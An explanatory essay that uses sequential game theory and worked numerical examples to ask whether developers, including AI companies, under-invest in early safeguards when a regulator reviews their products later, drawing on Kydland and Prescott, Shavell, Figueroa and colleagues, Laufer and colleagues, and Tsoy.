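# Do developers under-invest in early safeguards when a regulator reviews them later?

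## The developer moves first, the regulator second: the game and how it is solved

Safety regulation often involves two decisions made in sequence. The developer, the firm that designs and builds a product, first decides how much safety work to do during development. The regulator, the public body in charge of that kind of product, later reviews the result and approves it, blocks it, fines the developer or orders repairs. New medicines and new types of aircraft go through such a review before they can be sold, and researchers, legislators and the heads of some artificial intelligence (AI) companies have called for a similar review of the most capable AI models.

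Early safeguards are the safety work the developer does while it is still building, before any check. The review is the regulator's later decision. A late repair is a safeguard the developer adds after the review, which usually costs more than adding it early.

The prospect of a regulator's review can lead a developer to invest either less or more in early safeguards. A developer may invest less because it expects the regulator to look for problems later, or to approve the product because it already exists. It may invest more to prepare for the inspection. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show when each happens. It applies here because the developer's best choice depends on how the regulator will react, and the regulator's reaction depends on what the developer has done.

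### Who moves when, and who knows what

American drug law shows how the order of moves can matter. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill company tested a new liquid form of a common strep medicine for flavour, appearance and fragrance, then shipped 633 crates of it. The liquid contained a poison also used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died while inspectors tracked down the bottles around the country. A 1938 law required firms to send the Food and Drug Administration evidence of a new drug's safety before selling it, and gave the agency 60 days to refuse. Amendments in 1962 extended the period to 180 days and added clinical trials. *Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) uses this history to introduce approval regulation, under which a firm may not market a product, and sometimes may not even develop it, until the regulator has approved it based on safety tests.

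In Salvador's own proposal, a licensing scheme for AI models that borrows from aircraft certification, the regulator moves several times. It authorises a large training run (the computation that produces a model) before the run begins. During training it lists requirements, and the developer plans experiments to show that the model meets each one. After training the developer runs the experiments and the regulator checks the results. The regulator can therefore set requirements before the model is finished, but must wait for the finished model to apply them. Much depends on when it sets the requirements and whether it can change them afterwards.

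The players' own choices can determine who moves first. *Short-run policy commitment when investment timing is endogenous* (Dewit and Leahy, 2004) models a firm that can sink its investment before the government sets a subsidy or wait until afterwards. If the firm makes an irreversible investment early, it moves first and the government has to respond. If it waits to learn more about demand, the government moves first. A developer has less choice about when to invest in early safeguards, since by definition they come before the review. But the regulator can either settle its requirements before the developer has spent anything or leave them open until it reviews the product.

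In the simplest version of the game, each side sees everything the other has already done, which game theorists call perfect information. The developer knows the requirement, if the regulator has set one, and the regulator can measure the safeguards when it reviews them. *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (Apt and Simon, 2022) describes one kind of game like this, in which a leader moves and a follower sees the move and responds. Real reviewers see less, but this version is the right place to begin because missing information can't be the cause of any problem that appears in it.

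### Solving from the last move backwards

A small example in which a government moves second shows how such games are solved. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott used it informally in 1977, and the Nobel Prize's *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004) retells it. Storms threaten an empty stretch of land, and living there is so risky that society would be better off leaving it empty. If people settle there anyway, the government must either pay for protective works or leave them exposed. In the illustrative payoffs below, protection costs taxpayers 4. The government cares about the total payoff to society, including the settlers.

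| What happens | Settlers get | Society as a whole gets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody settles | 0 | 0 |
| People settle, the government protects them | 2 | −2 |
| People settle, the government refuses | −3 | −3 |

The game is solved backwards, starting with the government because it moves last. If people have settled, protecting them gives −2 and refusing gives −3, so the government protects them. The settlers can predict this, so they expect 2 from settling and 0 from staying away, and they settle. Society ends up at −2, when it could have had 0 if they had stayed away.

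The game is solved by backward induction, which Bonanno (2015) describes in *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)*. You start at any decision point where you already know the payoffs that follow from each option, pick the option that is best for whoever moves there, and write its payoffs next to that point. You repeat this until you reach the start of the game.

Suppose the government had announced that it would never pay for protection. If the settlers believed this, they would stay away, and the government would never have to act on the announcement. Neither side could then gain by changing its own plan, because the settlers would get no protection if they moved in, and the government's plan for that case would never be used. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only its own. A strategy is a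 complete plan, with a choice for every point at which the player might have to move, including points that are never reached. A Nash equilibrium can therefore include a choice that the player would not actually make. Here, the government would abandon its refusal on the day the first family moved in, but the refusal is never tested because the settlers stay away.

Reinhard Selten proposed a stricter test in 1965. A subgame is what remains of the game from some decision point onwards, and a subgame-perfect equilibrium is a set of strategies that forms a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those that play never reaches. "Stay away, and refuse if anyone comes" is not subgame-perfect, because once people have come, refusing is no longer the government's best choice. "Settle, and protect" is subgame-perfect. Apt and Simon prove that in a finite game with perfect information, backward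 induction finds exactly the subgame-perfect equilibria, and that there is only one if the players never face a tie between outcomes.

A threat is credible if whoever makes it would still want to carry it out when the time came. Selten's test rules out equilibria that depend on threats that aren't credible. In the *Award ceremony speech* for the 1994 economics prize, which Selten shared, Mäler named dealings between private agents and a government as one area where the idea had mattered. It also applies between firms, as in Bonanno's example of a monopolist who earns $5 million and threatens a newcomer with a price war. The war would leave both with nothing, while sharing the market would give each $2 million. Once the newcomer has entered, the monopolist does better by sharing, so a newcomer who foresees this ignores the threat.

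If the government in the storm example irreversibly fixes its answer before anybody moves, the settlers face a choice between 0 and −3 and stay away. Society gets 0 instead of −2. A government or regulator has commitment if it fixes its response before the others act and cannot change it later. It has discretion if it chooses whatever looks best when its turn comes. As the Nobel Prize paper stresses, discretion can cause a loss even when the government and its citizens want the same thing. Under discretion, the government in the example loses even though it always wants the best for society and never miscalculates, because by the time it chooses, people have already made the decisions that its choice could have influenced.

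Whether discretion leads to too much investment or too little depends on the case. Patents are another of Kydland and Prescott's examples. A government that can bind itself will weigh the monopoly a patent grants against the inventions it encourages. Once an invention exists, the patent can no longer encourage it, and only the cost of the monopoly is left to consider. Inventors who foresee this have less reason to invent. A government that cannot commit can therefore end up with too few inventions as well as too many houses on the storm coast.

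The method is only reliable if the game captures the players' real aims. Bonanno imagines two business partners dividing assets of $100,000. The senior partner can offer an even split or a 70–30 split, and if the junior partner refuses, they go to court, where the junior partner would end up with $20,000 after legal fees. A junior partner who cares only about money would accept $30,000, so the senior partner offers 70–30. If the junior partner would rather go to court than accept an unfair split, the senior partner offers an even split instead. Similarly, a regulator that wants to maximise total welfare may behave quite differently from one that mainly fears blame for an accident, so the game has to specify which it is.

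The other worry is that people do not always reason this far. In the ultimatum game one player proposes a division of some good and the other either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. Backward induction predicts that the proposer takes everything, or nearly everything, and Apt and Simon note that in experiments people often do otherwise. A company with lawyers and a large sum at stake may be more likely to reason by backward induction than a volunteer in a laboratory, but that is a guess.

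### Too little compared with what?

Arguments about whether developers invest "too little" go wrong when the speakers have different comparisons in mind. There are three levels of early safeguards to keep apart:

- The no-review level is what the developer would choose if no regulator were ever going to look.
- The expected-review level is what it chooses when it foresees the review and reasons backwards from it.
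- The social optimum is the level that maximises total welfare, counting the developer's profit, the benefits to everyone else and the harm.

Under-investment means that early safeguards fall short of the social optimum. A developer that expects a review may do far more than it would without one and still under-invest, in which case it would be a mistake to blame the review for the shortfall. Dewit and Leahy make all of these comparisons for their subsidy, and they find that a policy can correct the distortion it targets and create a new one. When neither the policy nor leaving the firm alone reaches the optimum, they find no general ranking of the two, so comparing them requires specific numerical values.

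Whether firms under-invest also depends on what the optimum includes. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a company that provides an AI model to several competing firms, and finds that under strong competition those firms can spend more on safety than the level that maximises "market welfare". In the main model, market welfare is the sum of profits and consumers' gains from buying the goods. It leaves out the direct harm that accidents do to consumers, though an appendix considers a broader measure. The result is informative about competition, but it is not evidence that firms do too much to protect the public.

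### A model with numbers

Suppose a product earns its developer a profit of 40 and gives everyone else a benefit of 60. Without safeguards, it also does expected harm of 100 to the public. Expected harm is an average over possible outcomes, so a one-in-ten chance of a loss of 1,000 counts as 100. The developer chooses a safeguard level s between 0 and 1, the share of the harm that the safeguards prevent, which leaves expected harm of 100(1−s).

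Preventing a share s of the harm costs the developer 80s², so preventing a quarter costs 5, half costs 20, and all of it costs 80. The cost is squared because the easy fixes usually come first and each further step costs more. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, use the same form of cost in a game between AI companies, for much the same reason. The figures are illustrative, and the units could be millions of dollars.

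With no review, the developer earns 40−80s². Safeguards only reduce this profit, because the harm falls on others, so the developer chooses s=0 and earns 40. The public gets a benefit of 60 and suffers a harm of 100, a net loss of 40, so society's total is zero.

Total welfare for any s is

40 + 60 − 100(1−s) − 80s² = 100s − 80s².

Raising s prevents harm at a constant rate of 100 and adds cost at a rate of 160s. The two rates are equal at s=0.625, which is therefore the social optimum. Welfare there is 62.5−31.25=31.25. Harm of 37.5 remains at the optimum, because further safeguards would cost more than the harm they prevent.

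| Safeguard level s | Cost of safeguards | Developer gets | Everyone else gets | Total welfare |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 40 | −40 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 7.2 | 32.8 | −10 | 22.8 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| 0.625 | 31.25 | 8.75 | 22.5 | 31.25 |
| 0.7 | 39.2 | 0.8 | 30 | 30.8 |
| 0.8 | 51.2 | −11.2 | 40 | 28.8 |
| 1 | 80 | −40 | 60 | 20 |

The table shows the no-review level (0) and the social optimum (0.625), but not the expected-review level, because that depends on what the developer expects the regulator to do, and the model has no regulator yet.

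### A standard that the regulator fixes in advance

Suppose the regulator announces a standard of 0.625 before the developer spends anything. At the review it will approve any product that meets the standard and block any that does not, and everyone knows it cannot depart from this rule.

The game is solved from the end, starting with the regulator's review. The regulator has already settled its response to every possible product, so the developer can work out what each of its options would earn. If it builds nothing, it gets 0. If it builds with safeguards below the standard of 0.625, the regulator blocks the product and the developer loses whatever it spent on them. If it reaches 0.625, it earns 40−31.25=8.75. If it goes further, to 0.65 for example, it earns only 6.2, because it spends 2.55 more on a product that would have been approved anyway. The highest of these payoffs is 8.75, so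 the developer meets the standard exactly and society gets its maximum of 31.25.

Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, credits this result to Brown (1973) and states it for negligence, the legal rule under which someone who causes an accident pays for it only if they took less care than the courts require. Let x be spending on care, p(x) the chance of an accident, and h the harm it does. The best level of care, x*, minimizes the total x+p(x)h. If the courts set the requirement at x*, a person who meets it pays only x*. Someone who takes more care spends extra for no benefit. Someone who takes less is liable and faces an expected cost of x+p(x)h, which is at least x*+p(x*)h and therefore more than x*. So a person does best by taking exactly the care the law requires. The same reasoning applies to the running model, where the penalty for falling short is losing the sale rather than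 paying for the harm.

The developer's profit falls as the standard rises and reaches zero where 80s²=40, at s≈0.707. Above that, complying costs more than the product earns, so the developer does best not to build. At exactly that point the developer is indifferent, and both building and not building are consistent with backward induction. The ultimatum game has a similar tie. The responder gains nothing by accepting a share of zero, so in one equilibrium the proposer takes everything and in another it takes all but one per cent. Laufer and colleagues similarly let either company in their game abstain, which leaves both with zero.

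Setting the standard too high can do much more harm than setting it too low. A standard of 0.55 is 0.075 too low, but it reduces welfare by only 0.45 from its maximum of 31.25. All of that welfare is lost at a standard of 0.71, which is 0.085 too high, because the developer then offers no product. Even a product at 0.8 would be better for society than none, with welfare of 28.8, but the developer would lose 11.2 on it, so the regulator would have to cover part of the cost. Tsoy similarly concludes that strict rules in the AI supply chain may drive the model provider out of the market, and that a subsidy would raise both safety and profits but require public money.

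A very low standard does produce under-investment. If the regulator sets the standard at 0.3, the developer meets it exactly and welfare is 22.8, a large improvement on zero but still 8.45 below the maximum. Since this is the developer's best response to the rule, the shortfall comes from the low standard, not the timing of the review.

### What the result depends on

Developers in this model never exceed the standard, partly because they bear none of the harm. Suppose courts made the developer pay for a fifth of it. Without a regulator, it would choose s=0.125, where the marginal cost of safeguards equals the liability they save, 20 per unit of s. A standard of 0.1 would then change nothing. A standard of 0.625 would still raise its safeguards to exactly 0.625, though its profit would fall to 1.25, and it would give up the product at any standard above about 0.64. In the general form, from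 Shavell's (1983) *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, each party takes the higher of the required level of care and the level that liability alone would induce. In Tsoy's model, too, a safety floor raises firms' spending only when it is above what they would do voluntarily.

In this model, if the standard were dropped and the developer had to pay for all the harm, it would not build a product that society wants. The developer would want the right level, s=0.625, but its profit there would be 40−37.5−31.25 = −28.75, because it would pay for all the harm while others received 60 of the benefit.

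To set a good standard, the regulator must also know how dangerous the product is. Suppose there are two developers, and that without safeguards one product would do harm of 60 and the other 140. Their optimal safeguard levels are 0.375 and 0.875. A regulator that knows only the average harm, 100, can do no better than a uniform standard of 0.625. Both developers will meet it exactly, so the developer of the less dangerous product over-invests and the other under-invests. In Shavell's 1983 model, the best uniform standard suits the average party for any spread of risks, so riskier parties do too little.

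A standard for safeguards also does not determine whether the product should exist. If the public benefit falls from 60 to 20 and nothing else changes, the optimal safeguard level is still 0.625. The developer still earns 8.75 by meeting it, so it still builds, but total welfare is now −8.75. Shavell's 2005 survey describes the same problem in negligence law, where people who take due care do not pay for the harm that remains and so engage too much in the risky activity. To prevent this, a regulator needs the power to refuse a product no matter how good its safeguards are.

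If the review catches a product without safeguards only half the time, a developer that spends nothing on them can expect to earn 20, more than the 8.75 it earns by complying. Compliance is more profitable only if the review catches at least 78 per cent of such products. A fine used instead of a block would have to be 31.25 if the regulator always caught the shortfall, and 62.5 if it did so half the time, which is more than the whole profit of 40. Shavell's 1983 paper makes a related point that liability is a weaker deterrent when victims may not sue or the party at fault cannot pay. Tsoy avoids the problem by assuming an audit with large enough fines.

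None of these qualifications depends on the review coming after the investment. When the regulator has fixed the right standard in advance and is sure to enforce it, the later review moves the developer from no safeguards to exactly the best level, so later review does not by itself cause under-investment. Three of the assumptions behind this result do involve the timing, and each can fail. First, the developer has to do the safety work itself. If a reviewer or another company will supply whatever is missing, the developer has reason to leave the work to them. In Laufer and colleagues' game, the company that moves first can cut its safety spending when only the later company has to meet the minimum. Second, the regulator has to block a finished and useful product that falls a little short, which a regulator with discretion may not want to do. Third, the developer has to know what the review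 will require, since a developer that must guess may aim too high or too low.

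## Leaving safety work to whoever comes later

A developer has little reason to add early safeguards if somebody else will add them later and pay for them. Suppose there is no standard for the same product as before, and a public agency adds whatever safeguards are still worth adding once the product is finished, at taxpayers' expense. The developer then adds nothing and earns 40, just as it would with no review.

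In this example, the agency raises the product to the best level still available when the product reaches it. If preventing a share s of the harm costs the developer 80s² early on but costs the agency 120s² later, the agency stops at s≈0.42 and total welfare is 20.8, compared with 31.25 if the developer had done the work early. If late repair cost only 64s², the agency would go on to 0.78 and welfare would be 39.1, so leaving the work until later would be better. The developer earns 40 in both cases, so it makes the same choice whether or not waiting is better.

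Charging the developer for safety work done later would change this incentive. If the developer had to reach the same level of safeguards either way, it would do the work whenever that was cheaper. The agency might accept weaker safeguards once the product exists, but that is a separate problem. Reviewers rarely repair products themselves, though. They are more likely to take over the work of finding out how dangerous a product is.

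### Who should look for the harm

Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, in *Regulation and responsible innovation* (2026), model a firm that divides a fixed stock of resources between building a product and investigating the harm it might do. Putting more into investigation makes the firm more likely to learn what the harm is but less likely to end up with a working product. One of their examples is OpenAI, which promised 20 per cent of its computing resources to a team working on long-term risks. The team never received that share, and OpenAI later disbanded it.

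The game runs in this order:

1. The firm divides its resources. If its investigation succeeds, everyone learns the harm, including the regulator.
2. If development succeeds, the firm puts the product on the market. The regulator cannot study or stop it before then.
3. If the regulator knows the harm, it either bans the product or allows it and fines the firm, up to the firm's whole profit.
4. If it does not know, it can investigate within a limited budget, or try to ban the product without proof. Courts or politicians may block such a ban. It cannot impose a fine without proof.

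The regulator counts the public's benefit, the harm and the money from fines, but not the firm's profit. Figueroa and colleagues justify this by pointing to agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration, whose main task is to protect the public.

Suppose the profit is still 40 and the public benefit 60, and the harm is either 10 or 150 (all figures are invented). The product is worth 100 to society before harm, so a planner who controlled both the firm and the regulator would allow the mild version and ban the severe one. Without evidence of which version it was, the planner would have to use the expected harm, which is 45 if the chance of the severe version is one in four, 80 if it is one in two, and 115 if it is three in four. The planner would allow the unexamined product in the first two cases and ban it in the third.

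Suppose a firm that puts a share p of its resources into investigation learns how harmful its product is with probability p and finishes the product with probability 1−p. The regulator can learn the harm with probability r at a cost of 22.5r². If the expected harm is 115, the regulator bans any product whose harm is unknown, which makes it worth nothing. Learning the harm is worth 22.5 on average, because one time in four the product turns out to be worth 90 and is released. If the firm does no investigating, the regulator's best choice is r=0.5, and society gets about 5.6, which is half of 22.5 minus a cost of 5.6. A planner would have the firm put a third of its resources into investigation. The product would then be finished only two times in three, but society would get 7.5 on average.

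At an expected harm of 45 or 80, the planner would have the firm do no investigating. Figueroa and colleagues state that early investigation is worthwhile only if the gain from knowing the harm early exceeds the value lost by lowering the product's chance of success. At these levels it does not, because the product is valuable enough on average and the regulator can still investigate afterwards.

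Figueroa and colleagues also ask how the ideal division of work changes as the product becomes more valuable while its expected harm stays the same. The firm's ideal share of investigation always falls, because failing to produce a valuable product is a bigger loss. The regulator's ideal effort rises until the product's total value equals its expected harm, then falls. Below that point, the regulator bans an unexamined product, and a needless ban does more damage as value rises, so the regulator should investigate more. Above it, the regulator allows an unexamined product, and fewer findings could change that decision as value rises. They therefore call the two efforts substitutes below the peak, where the regulator's effort replaces the firm's, and complements above it, where both fall. These results describe what a planner would choose, and the firm may have different reasons for its choice.

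### Why a firm would rather not know

Figueroa and colleagues prove that if the rules lead the regulator to do exactly what the planner would want, the firm does not investigate. The reason depends on how dangerous the product is expected to be.

When expected harm is 45, the regulator allows the product if nobody has proof, and the firm earns 40. If proof comes out, there is a one-in-four chance that it shows the severe harm and the regulator bans the product. Otherwise the firm keeps its 40 less any fine. The firm would therefore earn at most 30 on average if proof came out, so it would not want to investigate even if investigating were free. Larger fines discourage investigation further, because the regulator can only fine a firm once somebody has shown that its product is harmful.

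At 80, the regulator would want to ban the unexamined product because the public would lose 20 on average. But society as a whole, counting the firm's profit, would gain 20, so efficient rules have to forbid bans without proof. The firm is then in the same position as before, earning 40 if nobody knows and at most 20 if somebody finds out.

At 115, the efficient response to a lack of proof is a ban. This should give the firm a strong reason to investigate, because it could still sell its product if it had evidence that the product was the mild version. The regulator also needs to investigate, but on its own it does too little. Clearing a mild product is worth 90 to society but only 50 to the regulator, which ignores the firm's profit of 40. A fine of 40 closes this gap, because the regulator counts the fine as a gain. But the fine also takes all the firm's profit, so the firm earns nothing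 whether or not it investigates.

This last result depends on how a tie is broken. A firm that earns zero whatever it does is indifferent to investigating, and Figueroa and colleagues assume that it doesn't investigate. If the fine left the firm even a small profit, its choice would depend on how likely the regulator was to find the answer without its help. With the figures above, the firm investigates only if that likelihood is below one half, which is the likelihood the planner would want from the regulator. A fine of 39 therefore leads the firm to put in only about one per cent of its resources. But if investigation cost the regulator more, so that its ideal chance of success were 30 per cent, a fine just short of the whole profit would lead the firm to put in about 29 per cent of its resources, where the planner would want 41. The conflict between a well-behaved regulator and a careful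 firm is therefore more robust for products of low or moderate expected harm than for very dangerous ones.

### Making the regulator worse to make the firm better

If expected harm is below the public's benefit from the product, 60 in the example, no combination of fines, bans and budgets can make the firm investigate, because the regulator will allow an unexamined product anyway. If it is higher, the rules can let the regulator ban products without proof, keep the fine below the firm's profit and cut the regulator's budget for investigation. The firm then faces a probable ban that only its own evidence can prevent, and some profit if the evidence is good. At an expected harm of 115, different rules give these results:

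| Rules | Firm's share of resources spent investigating | Regulator's chance of finding the harm | Average welfare |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A planner controls both | 1/3 | 1/2 | 7.5 |
| Regulator acts efficiently, fine takes all the profit | 0 | 1/2 | 5.6 |
| Chance capped at 1/4, fine below 40 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 6.9 |
| Chance capped at 1/3, fine from 10 to just under 40 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 7.0 |
| Regulator never investigates, fine below 40 | 1/2 | 0 | 5.6 |

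In each row the regulator bans a product if nobody has proof of its harm. Capping the regulator's chance at a quarter makes the firm do exactly as much work as the planner would choose, but a cap of a third is slightly better overall because it wastes less of the regulator's ability. In the last row the firm has to supply all the evidence, which amounts to requiring approval before sale. The firm then over-invests, spending half its resources on investigation when a third would be best.

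Weakening the regulator is not always worthwhile. Figueroa and colleagues ran simulations with a product worth 2 to society, of which the public gets 1. At expected harms from 1.22 to 1.49, a planner would have the firm spend 34 to 40 per cent of its resources on investigation, but under the best available rules the firm does none, because the distortions needed to induce it would outweigh its benefits. At 1.65 and above, the best rules allow bans without proof, and the firm spends 38 to 46 per cent, slightly below the ideal. At the highest expected harm they tried, 2.46, those rules also limit the regulator's chance of finding the harm to 45 per cent, compared with an ideal of 64 per cent.

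The model leaves out an important reason for a firm to investigate its product, which is to make it safer. Figueroa and colleagues concentrate on products that their makers cannot easily change, such as asbestos or lead paint. A developer that can fix the problems it finds has more to gain from looking for them. The model also assumes that every finding becomes public. If firms could hide bad results, Figueroa and colleagues expect regulators to become more suspicious and more willing to ban products, which could make a firm more or less likely to investigate.

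### What a rival does to early investigation

Competition gives the firm another reason to divert resources from investigating harm. Figueroa and colleagues add a second firm, and the two compete for the whole market. Each firm's score is the resources it puts into development plus some luck, and the higher score wins. Investigating harm lowers a firm's chance of beating its rival as well as its chance of having a product. Findings are also public, so each firm can benefit from what the other discovers. For both reasons, each investigates less than a firm with the market to itself.

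How much less rivals investigate than a lone firm depends on how much luck affects the contest. In the numerical example, a lone firm would put 47.5 per cent of its resources into investigation. When luck plays little part, two rivals put in nothing. With more luck, each puts in 18 per cent, and the chance that at least one of them discovers the harm is 33 per cent. With more luck still, each puts in 29 per cent and the combined chance is 50 per cent, slightly higher than the lone firm's. So competition can produce more information about harm even though each competitor investigates less, and it can produce more than society would want. When the best-resourced product nearly always wins, the regulator has to investigate the harm itself.

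The number of competitors may also affect whether extra money improves safety. In a working paper on the race to build advanced AI, described by the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy, Dziuda and co-authors find that extra resources can improve safety in a market with few developers, because each can then afford to work on both safety and capability. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain.

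### When the later party is another company

A developer can also leave safety work to a customer. Laufer and colleagues (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2026) analyse a game between the maker of a general-purpose AI model and a specialist company that adapts the model for one use. Laufer gives an example in *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* (Fast Company Middle East, 2026) of a firm that turns a general model into software for summarising doctors' notes.

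The later mover in this game is a company in the market, not a reviewer. The regulator sets a safety floor before either company invests, enforces it strictly and makes no further choices, so a loss of safety can't come from the regulator changing its mind.

The simplest version has a single measure of safety, which starts at 0. The developer raises it first, and the specialist can then raise it further. Revenue equals the final safety level, as if customers paid for safety, and the two companies split it equally. Each company pays the square of the amount by which it raises safety, so raising it by 0.5 costs 0.25 and raising it by 1 costs 1.

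With no floor, the specialist moves last and considers only its own step. Each unit of safety earns it half a unit of revenue, and its marginal cost is twice the size of its step, so it adds 0.25 whatever the developer has done. The developer knows this, makes the same calculation about its own step, and also adds 0.25. Final safety is 0.5, and each company earns 0.25 in revenue less 0.0625 in cost, or 0.1875.

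Suppose the regulator sets a safety floor for the specialist's final product but none for the developer. If the developer invests nothing, the specialist will reach the floor alone as long as its half of the revenue covers the cost, which is true for any floor up to 0.5. The developer then earns half the floor and pays nothing, which is better than its 0.1875 profit without a rule once the floor exceeds 0.375. So for any floor between 0.375 and 0.5, the developer invests nothing, the specialist raises safety only to the floor, and the product is less safe than it would have been without the rule. The table shows the results for several floors.

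| Floor on developer | Floor on specialist | Developer's level | Final safety | Developer earns | Specialist earns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | none | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| none | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| none | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| none | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.297 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.215 | 0.103 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

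Laufer and colleagues call this backfiring. It happens only when the floor is weak, meaning the companies would have met it without any rule. A floor of 0.6 on the specialist raises safety, but the developer then contributes only enough to keep the specialist from giving up, and takes all the profit. Adding a floor on the developer doesn't help if that floor is too low, as the row with 0.1 and 0.45 shows. A floor on the developer alone never backfires.

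The effect extends beyond this example. In the version with a single measure of safety, Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak floor on the specialist backfires for every split of the revenue that gives both sides a share. When the companies also invest in performance, some such floor backfires in every game with squared costs where both would have invested in safety and performance without regulation, provided that work on one does not make the other too expensive. Laufer and colleagues also solved 49,686 games in which the companies renegotiate their shares after learning the rule, and found floors that backfired under each of three theories of bargaining.

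### Why both companies can gain from two floors

With floors of 0.5 and 1, the two companies earn 0.25 each instead of 0.188, and the product is twice as safe. They did not choose these levels on their own because each company pays the whole cost of its step but gets only half of the revenue it brings in, so each stops too early. Together they would earn the most if each added 0.5.

The developer and the specialist cannot reach that outcome by agreement. If the developer added 0.5, the specialist would add only 0.25, because it would then earn 0.3125 instead of the 0.25 it would earn by adding 0.5. Final safety would be 0.75, and the developer would earn 0.125, less than if it had never tried. The developer can foresee this, so it adds only 0.25. A binding floor on the specialist prevents it from adding less than agreed, and a floor on the developer prevents it from doing nothing and relying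 on the specialist's obligation. Laufer and colleagues describe this kind of regulation as a commitment device, and suggest that it may explain why some companies ask for regulation.

"Better off" refers only to the two companies. The game leaves out harm to outsiders, so it does not give a social optimum. If the public also gains from safety, as in the model of one developer and one regulator, the best level for society is above 1, and the companies under-invest even under the pair of floors that suits them both.

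### If the later party can do it more cheaply

One objection is that some safety work should wait. A company that writes software for doctors knows more about medical errors than a company that trains a general model, so there would be no point in making the general developer anticipate every clinic. Figueroa and colleagues accept this for investigation. In their model, when the firm should ideally do no early investigation, the rules that make the regulator act efficiently also produce the best overall outcome. They expect this to be roughly true of aerospace, where spare talent is scarce and regulators know how to assess harm. They expect the opposite for digital platforms, where investigation takes little from innovation and regulators find the harms hard to assess. In gene editing, both sides face high costs, and the responsibility is probably best shared.

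The objection is weaker in the game between two companies. Suppose the specialist can do safety work at a quarter of the developer's cost, with everything else unchanged. With no rule, the developer still adds 0.25 and the specialist now adds 1, for a total of 1.25. A floor of 1.2 on the specialist makes the developer drop out, and final safety falls to 1.2. The specialist spends 0.36 to reach that level alone, whereas the two would have spent only 0.288 if the developer had done a fifth of the work. Having the developer do nothing is wasteful because its first few steps are cheap, even though its later ones are expensive. If each company's costs rose in proportion to its work, the cheaper company should do everything and the objection would be right.

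Some of the developer's work is also hard for anyone else to do. Laufer points out in Fast Company Middle East that a company building on a general model cannot easily find weaknesses inherited from that model, and that the model's maker cannot foresee every clinical use.

Whether a developer invests in early safeguards may depend on whether other firms pay it for the safety work it saves them. In Tsoy's model of the AI supply chain, a minimum safety level for downstream firms never lowers the provider's investment and can raise it, whereas in Laufer and colleagues' game such a rule can backfire. Tsoy attributes the difference to that game's simple costs and its lack of competition and bargaining between the firms. The timing of the bargain looks especially important. Tsoy's provider invests first and negotiates its fee afterwards, so it can charge downstream firms more if its model saves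 them safety work. In Laufer and colleagues' game, the companies fix their revenue shares before the developer invests, so the developer gets none of the specialist's savings.

Tsoy's provider still receives only part of the value it creates, so it may under-invest even when the downstream firms would together gain by paying it to do more. Each firm negotiates its own fee, and they make no joint payment. Tsoy's model also covers only everyday errors, such as bad advice from a travel agency's chatbot. It leaves out catastrophic errors, whose costs could fall mostly on people outside these contracts.

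## A regulator that gives way once the product exists

A developer may also leave out a safeguard because it expects that nobody will ever add it. Suppose a safeguard is worth 20 to society. It costs the developer 10 to build in during development, but 25 to add after the review, because other parts of the product then need reworking. The regulator wants the best result for society, counting both the developer's costs and the public's safety, and it decides only at the review whether to order the safeguard.

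If the safeguard is missing at the review, adding it then would cost 25 and bring a benefit of 20, so the regulator waives it. The developer foresees this and never builds the safeguard, because building it early would cost 10 and skipping it costs nothing. Society loses the net gain of 10 that building it early would have brought.

The problem disappears if late repair costs 15. The regulator would then order the developer to add a missing safeguard, because 20 exceeds 15. The developer would rather pay 10 now than 15 later, so it adds the safeguard early and the regulator never has to give the order.

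The regulator's threat therefore fails only when a safeguard's value lies between its early and late costs, so that it is worth adding early but not late. A small difference in the late cost can decide the outcome, since the developer builds the safeguard if that cost is 19 but not if it is 21. This gives the developer a reason to make its product hard to fix. If late repair would cost 15, a design that raised the cost to 21 would save the developer the 10 it would have spent on the early safeguard, so the developer would pay almost 10 for that design.

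Economists call this a hold-up problem. Breitscheidel and Gersbach (2005), in *Self-Financing Environmental Mechanisms*, trace the name to the case of a firm that sells to a single buyer. Once the firm has sunk its investment, the buyer can offer a price that covers only running costs, so a firm that expects this does not invest. Under regulation, a developer that has not built the safeguard has more leverage than one that has.

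### Which threats to block are credible

The running model shows how far a regulator will give way. In that model, the regulator got the best outcome by committing to block anything below s=0.625. Suppose instead that it announces the same standard but isn't bound by it at the review, where it can only approve or block.

Blocking gives everybody zero from then on. Approving gives the public 60−100(1−s) and the developer 40. The cost of the safeguards, 80s², does not affect the comparison, because the developer has already paid it.

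| Safeguard level s | Public gets if the regulator approves | Public and developer together get | A regulator that counts only the public | A regulator that also counts profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −40 | 0 | blocks | approves (a tie) |
| 0.2 | −20 | 20 | blocks | approves |
| 0.4 | 0 | 40 | approves (a tie) | approves |
| 0.5 | 10 | 50 | approves | approves |
| 0.625 | 22.5 | 62.5 | approves | approves |

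A regulator that counts only the public's benefit and harm approves any product with s of at least 0.4. It can credibly threaten to block a product at 0.2 but not one at 0.5. The developer stops at 0.4, spends 12.8 and earns 27.2. The public breaks even, so total welfare is also 27.2, 4.05 below the maximum.

If the regulator also counts the developer's profit, it approves at s=0. Approving and blocking are equally good by its measure at that point, and any safeguards make approval better, so it cannot credibly threaten to block. The developer spends nothing on safeguards and earns 40, and total welfare is zero, the same as with no review. Total welfare is higher under a regulator that ignores the developer's profit. A developer unsure which kind of regulator it will face may choose more safeguards to be safe.

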